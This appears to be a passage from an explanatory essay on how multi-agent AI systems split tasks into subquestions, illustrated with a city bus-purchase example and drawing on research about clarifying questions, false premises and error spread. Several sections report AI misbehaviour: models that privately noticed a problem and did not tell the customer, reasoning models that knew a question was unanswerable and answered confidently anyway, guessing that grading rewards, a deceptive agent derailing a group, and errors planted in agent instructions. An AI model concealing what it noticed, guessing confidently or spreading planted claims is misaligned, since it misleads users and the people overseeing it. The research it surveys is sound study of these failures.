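Scoring single replies can be even more misleading when the scorer didn't write the question. "Yes, there is power for 40 buses" looks like a good answer to anyone who doesn't know that the coordinator was worried about parking. A worker that guesses instead of asking may then score close to 1 even when its guess is wrong.

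One drawback of scoring the final result is that the work has to be done first. In software, this takes an agent up to 30 steps for every set of questions the model tries. The result also doesn't show which question helped.

### Rewarding useful questions

Vijayvargiya and colleagues got around this by scoring the questions themselves. They trained a small model called CLARITI, which reads a bug report and writes questions for the user before a separate agent starts work. Its reward is the average of four scores:

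*r* = ¼ (*r*<sub>new</sub> + *r*<sub>specific</sub> + *r*<sub>answerable</sub> + *r*<sub>relevant</sub>).

The first score falls if the model asks for something already in the report, such as the exit code when the report says that a program failed with exit code 1. The second falls if the questions repeat one another or would fit almost any bug. The third is the share of questions that the user could answer, judged by whether the answer is in the full report. The fourth gives more credit for questions about the kinds of information with high Shapley values. The model has to pass each test before it gets credit for the next, so it can't earn points by asking for information already in the report.

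The researchers tried this on 250 bug reports with information removed. A simulated user answered from the full report.

| Who wrote the questions | Questions per report | Bugs fixed | Share of lost success recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% | 69% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% | 75% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% | 100% |

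CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three bugs and could easily be chance. Its main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. About a quarter of its questions were about error information, compared with a tenth of GPT-5's. On one report, CLARITI asked no questions, while GPT-5 asked only ones the user couldn't answer.

The reward for answerable questions seems to matter a great deal. Without it, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, barely more than when it asked no questions. The reason is unclear, because the share of answerable questions hardly changed (34% instead of 37%). Even the fully trained model wrote mostly questions that the user couldn't answer.

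CLARITI learned what to ask, but it had little practice in deciding whether to ask, since every report in the test had something missing.

### Training the caller

A question is also evidence that the assignment could have been better. Feng and colleagues use subagents' requests to train the main model to write better assignments, much as Toyota looks for the cause after someone pulls the cord. The method has three steps:

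1. A model reads each request and decides whether the assignment was at fault, given what the main model knew at the time.
2. If so, it writes a short hint. After the crime example, the hint was to include the rates that the main model had already collected.
3. The main model trains to make the decisions it would have made with the hint, but without seeing it.

If the user changes the task halfway through, a subagent may need new instructions even though the original ones weren't wrong. Blaming the main model every time a subagent asks for new instructions would teach it to avoid such requests, perhaps by giving subagents vaguer goals that are harder to object to.

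The researchers trained a small main model this way while also rewarding it for successful tasks. It completed 49.2% of the GAIA2 tasks, compared with 46.1% when rewarded only for success. The difference is about four tasks, so the benefit is still uncertain. But the method can learn even from a successful task, such as the crime example, because the request shows where the assignment fell short.

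## What if a subquestion makes sense alone but serves the wrong plan?

A worker who gets a clear, answerable question with no bearing on the decision has no reason to complain, which makes this the hardest defect to report. PORCHESTRA's main model can learn only from assignments that its subagents complain about, so it can't learn from this defect when no one reports it. In a 2020 experiment by Ought, people who each judged one step of an argument accepted some false claims, in a few cases because the contrary evidence was elsewhere in the text. Someone who sees more of the plan has a better chance of noticing such a flaw, but there is little evidence yet on how much the extra context helps.

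### The right answer to the wrong question

In the bus tree, the worker who looks up the lowest list price finds $390,000, and the coordinator multiplies it by 80 to get $31.2 million. If the city has $35 million to spend, the council will read that the plan is affordable. Every step is correct, but the maker's two-year waiting list rules out delivery next year.

Making workers more suspicious wouldn't help. Suppose 20 of a tree's 1,000 subquestions are useless and workers can't tell which. If each worker has a 10% chance of objecting on a hunch, the coordinator will get about 100 objections, and only about two of them will concern useless questions, the same 2% it would find by picking questions at random.

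Statisticians worry about seeing an effect that isn't there and about missing one that is. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, added a third error, the chance of solving the wrong problem. They proposed to analyze it by comparing how good a situation looks when people frame the problem in different ways. The bus plan, for example, looks fine when framed as a question about money but is impossible when framed as a question about supply.

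### The XY problem

Programmers who answer questions online call a common version of this the XY problem. Someone wants to achieve one thing, decides on a way to do it, gets stuck, and asks only about the step where they are stuck. (Writers disagree about which letter stands for the goal and which for the step.)

In an example on xyproblem.info, Bob asks how to print the last three characters of a filename. A helper tells him, then asks what he really wants. Bob wants the file extension, which isn't always three letters long. The helper then gives him a command that works for extensions of any length.

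The helper asked because three was an oddly specific number. The list-price question contains no such clue, since people thinking of buying buses naturally want to know the price.

*How To Ask Questions The Smart Way*, a guide for people seeking technical help, makes the asker responsible for describing the goal first and then the step. It warns that people often don't realize they are on the wrong path. In a decomposition tree the asker is the caller, so this is the same as advising the caller to give a commander's intent.

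### Does knowing the goal help AI models?

For *XYBench*, Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 8,115 questions of this kind. For example, someone whose cupcake frosting keeps sliding off asks what would thicken it, when the real problem is that the cupcakes are still warm. Most of the questions are synthetic, but 1,557 come from the programming site Stack Overflow, and the researchers gathered another 102 by hand from other forums and their own experience. They compared the answers of five AI models with those that people had given:

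| Share of answers that | Models, Stack Overflow | People, Stack Overflow | Models, hand-gathered | People, hand-gathered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed the literal request | 75–86% | 58% | 82–86% | 46% |
| Offered a solution to the real problem | 59–71% | 67% | 48–63% | 95% |
| Focused mainly on the real problem | 35–41% | 55% | 29–36% | 82% |
| Identified the misconception | 47–60% | 79% | 45–52% | 79% |

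The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The researchers found the Stack Overflow questions by searching for discussions where someone had mentioned an XY problem, so in each at least one person had already noticed it.

The models could recognize a better answer more easily than produce one. Given a literal answer and one that dealt with the real problem, they chose the second for 71–84% of the Stack Overflow questions. This suggests that a model might do better at reviewing subquestions than at objecting to them unprompted as a worker.

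Yerukola and colleagues also told the models what the asker really wanted. The models then focused on the real problem up to twice as often, but most still did so less often than people, and the models still lagged behind people at explaining the misconception. A subcall that knows the purpose of its question may therefore give a more useful answer without telling its caller that the question was wrong. The caller may then ask other workers the same sort of question.

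*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had the real goal. It took tasks from six benchmarks, left the instructions intact, and added a confident but wrong suggestion such as "I think you need to update sshd_config". Success rates fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest fall was Gemini 3.1 Pro's, from 67% to 36% on tasks in a computer terminal. A general warning about XY problems reduced that loss by more than half but didn't help the same model fix software bugs.

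In an average of 92% of simulated customer service conversations, three Gemini models recognized in their private reasoning that something was wrong. In 23% to 34% of those conversations, depending on the model, they never told the customer. So a subcall may notice a problem and not tell its caller, even if it has a label for objections and a reason to use it.

### Judging a film review one step at a time

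Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes an experiment on whether people can check an argument if each sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims, each with supporting quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the case.

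The judges did not see the review. Some saw a subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if the subclaims were true. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Ought analyzed 49 of these trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. It collected 2,722 judgments across three versions of each tree. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. The largest version, depth 2, included both subclaims and quotations. It had 207 steps in all, with an average of 7.5 judgments per step.

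The judges disagreed so much that the results depended on how Ought combined their estimates. Ought had to choose which estimate to use for each step, such as the median or nearly the lowest, and how high that estimate had to be for the step to pass. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that Ought accepted.

| Estimate used for each step | Needed to pass | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
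|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the lowest (1st percentile) | 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| Nearly the lowest (1st percentile) | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The first row looks best because Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with precision above 80%. Even there, the 91% precision comes from only 11 accepted claims, 10 of which were true, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to nearly 100%. The last row is hardly better than rejecting every claim, which would have been 51% accurate. Ought acknowledges these problems and also that its own employees, who knew the experiment's aim, wrote the claims.

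It could not show that depth 2 worked better than a simpler version without subclaims, which reached 82% precision and 36% recall with its own best settings. This matters because factored cognition needs larger trees to do better than small ones.

### The high-school activists

One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and described "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college. Ought explains that in such cases the claim is more than 60% likely given the quotation alone, but less than 10% likely given the full review.

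The second expert knew this but could reply only with quotations totaling 200 characters, too few to show evidence scattered through the review. The judges couldn't have known that this evidence existed. A judge could have asked to see the whole review, but nothing marked this step as more doubtful than the other 206, and asking every time would have defeated the purpose of dividing the work.

Most of the mistakes were easier to avoid than this. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under the settings in the third row of the table. (A precision of 60% implies eight.) Ambiguous or figurative evidence contributed to three of the mistakes. In eight of the nine, judges overlooked that part of the claim had no evidence.

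For instance, one claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the politics excited the reviewer, who was in fact excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. A careful judge could have noticed this gap without reading the review. Simpler steps and better training might therefore prevent many such mistakes, though they would help less in the case of the high-school activists.

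### Why it helps to stay in the room

Ought had raised the general problem in its taxonomy of ways to divide up work. A large tree can fail even though, in Ought's words about its workers, "none of them take actions that locally look like mistakes". The list-price question could arise this way:

1. Should the city electrify its bus fleet next year?
2. What would it cost?
3. What would the buses cost?
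4. What is the lowest list price?

Each question is a reasonable part of the one above it, but "next year" disappeared at the second step.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compared factored cognition to a meeting where people give a report and then leave. In an ordinary meeting, someone may sit quietly for half an hour, then speak up unasked to say they tried a colleague's proposed idea last week and it failed. Byrnes thinks much of human understanding works this way, with many pieces of knowledge that come to mind when something cues them. He is cautiously pessimistic about factored cognition because its workers have already left when the cue comes. The writer he was replying to agreed this was a problem but thought it might be solvable.

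In the bus project, the depot worker might learn about the two-year wait while looking up charging plugs. The wait doesn't belong in an answer about the depot, and by the time the coordinator chooses the cheapest bus, the worker is no longer available.

Having every worker follow all the others' work would take a lot of reading. If 1,000 workers each read all 1,000 answers, at 100 words per answer, they would read 100 million words in total. To reduce the reading, workers could instead leave unexpected facts in a shared record, which the coordinator searches before relying on an answer. But a worker has to guess which facts might matter to somebody else, whereas a person in a meeting can wait until a fact becomes relevant.

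### How often is the plan at fault?

An answer can be wrong even when the subquestions are sound. In *Rethinking Decomposition*, Liao, Gill and colleagues (2026) had AI models turn ordinary questions into database queries, either directly or by splitting each question up, solving the parts and combining them. On 100 questions about American bridges, GPT-4o got 90% right when it worked directly and 86% when it split up most of the questions. Three other models also scored lower when they split up most questions, and none of the comparisons showed a statistically significant benefit from splitting.

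People then checked whether 258 of the subquestions were valid and relevant to the original question, and found that they generally were. Liao and colleagues therefore suspect that most errors arose when the models wrote the queries and combined the parts. But planning is easy for a database question because the model can see which tables and columns exist, whereas a coordinator has no list of everything that could stop a bus from arriving.

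### Which remedies would catch which defects?

| Remedy | What it could catch in the bus tree | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tell workers the purpose | The useless list price, if that worker knows about the waiting list | A question that nobody asked |
| Have someone review the whole plan | Charging hours in one branch that conflict with the night timetable in another | The closed grant, unless the reviewer knows about it |
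| Make several plans independently | Delivery dates, if at least one plan includes them | A false premise that all the planners share |
| Check relevance when answers return | The waiting list, if the reply mentions it | The same problem behind a bare "$390,000" |

A reviewer or a second planner might also notice that "handle" is vague. None of the experiments described here planted useless subquestions in a tree and counted how many each remedy caught, so the table is based mostly on reasoning.

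*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) has one model criticize another's plan before a robot or simulated agent acts on it, and reports that criticism in plain language can catch a high share of the errors. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compares a model's plan with one written by a person, checking each against the other. Applied to the bus tree, this comparison would mark the delivery question as missing and might mark the list price as irrelevant. The comparison is a good way to study planning, but anyone who already has a good human plan has less need for the model's.

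*Meta-Agent* (2026) separates failures into those that arise within one agent, those inherited from an earlier agent, and structural failures, which come from a flawed decomposition. The type of failure affects what the coordinator should do next. The list price case is a structural failure, so if the coordinator sent the question back to the worker, it would only get the same correct price.

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) propose separate checks for single steps, for how the steps fit together, and for the final answer. They built only the first and last for a pilot with a small model and five questions. In one run, a mistake got through that they say only the check on how steps fit together could have caught. Adding a planning stage without that check made the system markedly worse. With so few questions, this is only a hint that planning needs its own check.

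A reviewer can easily read one question and the ten below it, though not a whole tree of a billion workers. Adding one such review per caller would increase the number of calls by about 10%. But reviewers would probably approve all three splits that led to the list price, because each looks reasonable next to the question above it. They also need to see the root question to notice that "next year" has disappeared.

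*Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* points out that consultants from different fields tend to see the same situation as a problem in their own specialty. *Dialectical Decision Theory* proposes reducing errors of the third kind with a dialectical method, which sets opposing views against each other. In a tree, the coordinator could get several plans by asking one model to plan as a finance officer and another as a fleet manager, who would be more likely to think of delivery dates.

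How the coordinator combines the plans matters a lot. Suppose each of five independent plans has a 30% chance of including delivery dates. A majority vote would include them only 16% of the time, but keeping every question that appears in any plan would include them 83% of the time. Keeping every question also lets in more useless ones. The real gain would be smaller because copies of one model tend to forget the same things.

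*ComposeRAG* (2025) answers questions that take several lookups. Once the answers are in, a model can review the full record of subquestions and answers. It is told to assume that the decomposition may be wrong, and it either approves the decomposition or suggests a better one.

A coordinator could also ask whether a different answer would have changed the decision. If the buses can't arrive next year, no price would change it. But a coordinator who thinks only money matters will think the price question passes this test, because 80 buses at $500,000 each would cost $40 million and exceed the budget.

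The coordinator therefore needs to learn something it didn't ask about. The worker who looked up the price probably read the maker's website, which may also have mentioned the waiting list. If the coordinator had also asked for "anything else a buyer should know", the worker could have passed this on without knowing what was wrong with the plan.

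## How far does a confident answer to a false-premise question travel?

The $390,000 list price was correct, though useless. A worker who answers a question with a false premise may instead return a wrong figure, and callers higher in the tree can build on it without ever seeing the premise. AI models still fail to challenge many false premises. In experiments, one planted error sometimes reached every agent in a system, although checks that blocked individual claims usually kept it out of the final product.

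### A question and its presupposition

A presupposition is something that has to be true for a question to have a direct answer. For example, the question "How much of the purchase price will the state's electric-bus grant cover?" presupposes that the city can get the grant, which is false because the grant has closed.

The direct answers "40%" and "only 10%" give different amounts, but both imply that the city can get the money. A caller who reads either one will reasonably conclude that the worker looked into the grant and found nothing wrong. Even "I couldn't find the percentage" leaves that impression. The caller learns of the problem only if the reply addresses the presupposition, as "The grant has closed" does.

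*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a judge model to score AI models' replies to questions with false presuppositions. A reply gets 1 point if it corrects the presupposition, rejects it or reframes the question, and 0 if it treats the presupposition as true. If the question were what percentage a closed grant pays, "40%" would score 0, even if the grant did pay 40% before it closed.

### From "up to 40%" to $18.7 million

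Suppose the grant worker finds last year's program guide. The caller is a cost worker, who reports to the coordinator, who reports to the council. As before, the city has $35 million to spend, and the 80 buses cost $31.2 million.

| Sender | Message | What the sender left out |
|---|---|---|
| Grant worker | "According to last year's guide, the grant covers up to 40% of the price for cities that qualify." | Whether the grant is still open |
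| Cost worker | "The grant covers 40%, so the buses will cost the city $18.7 million." | "Up to", "that qualify" and the age of the guide |
| Coordinator | "The city can buy the fleet for $18.7 million, which leaves $16.3 million for chargers." | The grant |

Each sender shortened the message sensibly, and nobody lied. But the council may now order $10 million worth of chargers when it has only $3.8 million left. A council member who knows the grant has closed can't correct the mistake, because the final report doesn't mention a grant.

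This is an example of what *Organizations* (March and Simon, 1958) calls uncertainty absorption. People draw a conclusion from some evidence and pass on the conclusion without the evidence. The next person can't check the reasoning and can only decide how far to trust the sender. The doubts of Columbia's engineers faded this way as their analysis moved up to senior managers.

Organizations need uncertainty absorption, because a coordinator who had to read every guide and price list would have no reason to delegate. But the cost worker dropped the most important condition along with many unimportant details.

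### How often do AI models accept a false premise?

CREPE, (QA)² and FalseQA are early tests from 2023, when even models trained to find false presuppositions often missed them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, including FalseQA, into a test with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some have false premises, and others lack information or are about things nobody knows. A model abstains if it avoids a definite answer, for example by saying it doesn't know or pointing out what is wrong with the question.

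False premises were among the problems that the 20 models tested persistently struggled with, and larger models did hardly any better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can internally detect that a problem has no solution and still not say so.

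Those models are old now. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested models that were in use in December 2025 on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five requests that expressed more and more belief in it. For the grant, these might be:

1. "Is the grant open to new applicants?"
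2. "I think the grant is still open. Is that right?"
3. "What evidence shows that the grant is open?"
4. "Write an article explaining that the grant is open."
5. "Write a report, with official sources, proving that the grant is open."

The table shows how often each model disagreed with a false claim, averaged over the five versions:

| Model | With little or no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
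| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 73% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63% | 68% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 55% | 67% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45% | 58% |

Even with reasoning, the models left 26% to 42% of false claims unchallenged, though some of these replies were neutral and didn't endorse the claim. With the most insistent wording, the unchallenged share rose to between 37% and 70%. This is a bad sign for a tree in which each caller states the premise more firmly than the last. But the most insistent versions also asked for a one-sided piece of writing, so the models may have been responding to the type of task as well as to the firmness.

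Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which two of the models supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning before reaching a confident conclusion. In these cases, uncertainty absorption happened within a single worker, before the caller received anything.

Reasoning helped a little in this test and hurt in AbstentionBench, possibly because it helps a model recall facts that contradict a false claim but also gives it more opportunity to invent missing information.

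### Nonsense questions

Newer models differ widely on BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms in ways that make no sense. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, clearly rejecting the nonsense 91% of the time. Qwen 3.5 did so 78% of the time, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 48%, and DeepSeek V3.2 13%. Turning on reasoning lowered the score for several model families. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time until the second half of 2025, so some have improved quickly.

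One weakness of the ranking is that its winner, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the three judges. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique, argues that the benchmark confuses noticing nonsense with a particular style of reply, because it rewards models for refusing to engage.

These questions are also easier to catch than the grant question in one respect, because a model can detect the nonsense from their wording and its background knowledge.

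### Do models guess when they don't know?

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures a related habit with AA-Omniscience, its test of factual questions. It counts how often a model answers anyway when it can't answer correctly. In autumn 2026 this rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon also had the highest overall score on the test, so its low rate didn't come just from refusing to answer.

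These rates measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, not how often it accepts a false premise. A model with a low rate would probably answer "I don't know" if asked whether the grant was open. But the question in the tree is how much the grant covers. A model that remembers the program guide can answer that, so it has no reason to say it doesn't know.

In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that models guess partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score. The depot worker whose clarifying questions scored 0 had the same incentive to guess.

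They proposed giving 0 points for abstaining and subtracting points for wrong answers. The test would announce a confidence threshold *t* and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. If a model's answer has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would expect to lose 0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. Artificial Analysis uses a scoring rule of this kind, in which a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. That corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

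Kalai and colleagues wanted the leading benchmarks to adopt such rules, because a few special tests of honesty can't outweigh many others that reward guessing. That would help with workers who know they are unsure, but less with the grant question, because the worker may be quite sure of the 40%. A test with only sound questions also never rewards a model for noticing a false premise, however it scores mistakes.

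### How far does one planted error spread?

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an error in six popular frameworks for connecting AI agents. They added an outdated notice about moving a data source to the first agent's instructions. They counted how many agents repeated the notice or relied on it, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the error, including agents whose job was to review the work.

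In the two frameworks where a supervisor directs a group of workers, all the agents adopted an error that started with the supervisor, but only 10% in one framework and 16% in the other adopted an error that started with one worker. A caller in a decomposition tree is in the supervisor's position, since it can put the same false premise into every question it writes.

The number of agents an error affects doesn't measure the damage it does, though. Only three senders handled the grant figure in the bus tree, but the council still received the wrong budget.

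Repetition also helps an error spread. In the model that Xie and colleagues fitted to their data, an agent that hears the error from *k* others adopts it in that round with probability

1 − (1 − *β*)<sup>*k*</sup>,

where *β* is the chance of adopting it from one of them. For agents that all talk to one another, they estimated *β* at 0.37. One colleague would then persuade an agent 37% of the time, three would do so 75% of the time, and five 90%. But if all five are repeating the same outdated notice, the fifth adds no evidence that the first didn't provide.

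*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found a similar problem in groups where each agent held part of the evidence. Honest agents could usually combine their evidence to work out the facts, but a single deceptive agent with a key piece often prevented this. Other agents sometimes kept passing on the false evidence after the deceptive one had left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the groups less likely to agree on the wrong answer, but left them uncertain rather than leading them to the right one.

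### When do errors die out?

When Xie and colleagues stated a false claim plainly in an ordinary message, instead of in the first agent's instructions, it almost never reached the final product. The main exception was one framework working on multi-step logic and calculation problems, where the claim reached the final product in 47% of runs.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that passing work along a chain of agents can remove errors. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported or incorrect claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. But accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents seem to have removed or weakened some true statements.

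These agents could see the original request and everything the earlier agents had written. They were also working on well-known subjects, so they could recognize many mistakes from memory. But the coordinator in the bus tree sees only "$18.7 million" and doesn't know about the grant closure. An error is probably most likely to survive when it is in the instructions and the workers have no other source to check it against.

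### Which checks stopped the error?

Xie and colleagues also tested several defenses against planted false claims, many of them disguised to look credible. Their own method splits every message into single claims and compares each with a record of confirmed claims. If a claim follows from the record, the method passes it on. If a claim contradicts the record, the method returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence. It treats any other claim as uncertain, and can either label it and pass it on or try to verify it.

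| Check | Final products free of the error | Free of the error and usable |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own work | 32% | 32% |
| A guard checks whole messages | 79% | 11% |
| A guard checks which agent may act next | 76% | 16% |
| Claim by claim, uncertain claims labeled | 89% | 88% |
| Claim by claim, all uncertain claims verified | 94% | 93% |

The two guards often kept the error out of the final product by disrupting the work, so they rarely left anything usable. Checking individual claims let the rest of the job continue. Verifying every uncertain claim used 2.7 times as much text per good result as labeling those claims, and gained five percentage points.

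Detecting errors did little unless the system also blocked or returned the false claims. When the researchers turned off that step, only 3% of final products were clean, compared with 2% with no defense. The hospital alerts had the same weakness, because they went to an unread inbox.

The method depends on what its record contains. The researchers built a collection of reference facts for it, but a tree's record would not show that the grant had closed unless somebody had looked that up. A tree would also need to check both questions and answers, because the false premise first appears in the question to the grant worker.

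### One hundred subquestions

A small rate of false premises adds up quickly in a large tree. Suppose a tree has 100 subquestions and each has a 2% chance of containing a false premise, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup> = 87%.

If workers catch 90% of false premises, each subquestion has a 0.2% chance of containing one that nobody catches. The chance that at least one gets through is then 1 − 0.998<sup>100</sup>, or 18%. The result depends heavily on the catch rate and the size of the tree:

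| Share of false premises that workers catch | At least one gets through, 100 subquestions | At least one gets through, 1,000 subquestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | Almost certain |
| 70% | 45% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 18% | 86% |
| 99% | 2% | 18% |

The better models in the test by Sathyanathan and colleagues challenged roughly 70% of false claims. The test didn't measure how often workers catch false premises in subquestions, but the result suggests that a tree of 100 subquestions shouldn't rely on its workers alone to catch them. To be equally safe, a tree ten times as large needs workers who miss false premises at a tenth of the rate.

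Workers who look harder for false premises will also object more often to sound questions. Suppose they wrongly flag 5% of sound questions. On average, the tree has 98 sound questions and 2 with false premises, so callers receive 4.9 false flags and 1.8 true ones. If checking a flag takes ten minutes, callers spend 67 minutes checking flags, 49 of them on sound questions, so they can serve fewer workers.

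Some callers will ignore flags, as Claude Code's users did with permission prompts. Others may accept the flags and drop sound questions. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checks for false presuppositions make a model worse at answering questions in general. Cutting the false flag rate from 5% to 1% would leave about one false flag for every two true ones, which most callers could tolerate.

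### When every copy misses the same thing

The calculation assumes that workers make their mistakes independently, but copies of one model often don't. Suppose 20 subquestions all depend on the grant being open, and each worker has a 10% chance of missing that it has closed. In both cases below, an average of two workers miss it:

- If their mistakes are independent, it is almost certain that somebody will object, and the coordinator can warn the rest.
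- If they all share one blind spot, there is a 90% chance that all 20 will object and a 10% chance that none will. In the second case the coordinator gets 20 answers that seem to support one another.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) warns that agents can repeat an unsupported claim until it looks like a consensus. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) compares this to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory.

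A second opinion also helps less when both workers tend to miss the same false premises. In the tree of 100 subquestions, having a second worker check every question would cut the chance of an uncaught false premise from 18% to 2% if the two made mistakes independently. But suppose the workers are copies of one model, and every copy misses the same 8% of false premises, perhaps because they involve events after the model's training ended. A second copy would then reduce the chance only to about 15%, and using ten copies would still leave it at about 15%.

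A worker with different information would help more than another copy. That worker could be a different model, a person at the grant office, or the same model with a search tool and an instruction to check whether the program is still open. *When Truth Is Distributed* recommends tracking where evidence came from and whether two sources are independent, so that repetition doesn't count as confirmation.

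Callers can do a simple version of this by passing on the condition an answer depends on. The coordinator's report would then read, "$18.7 million, if the grant is still open. Our source is last year's guide." With 100 subquestions, the council can't read every condition, so each caller should keep only those that would change its answer if false. Without the grant, the buses cost $12.5 million more, so this condition should reach the council, where somebody may know that the grant has closed.
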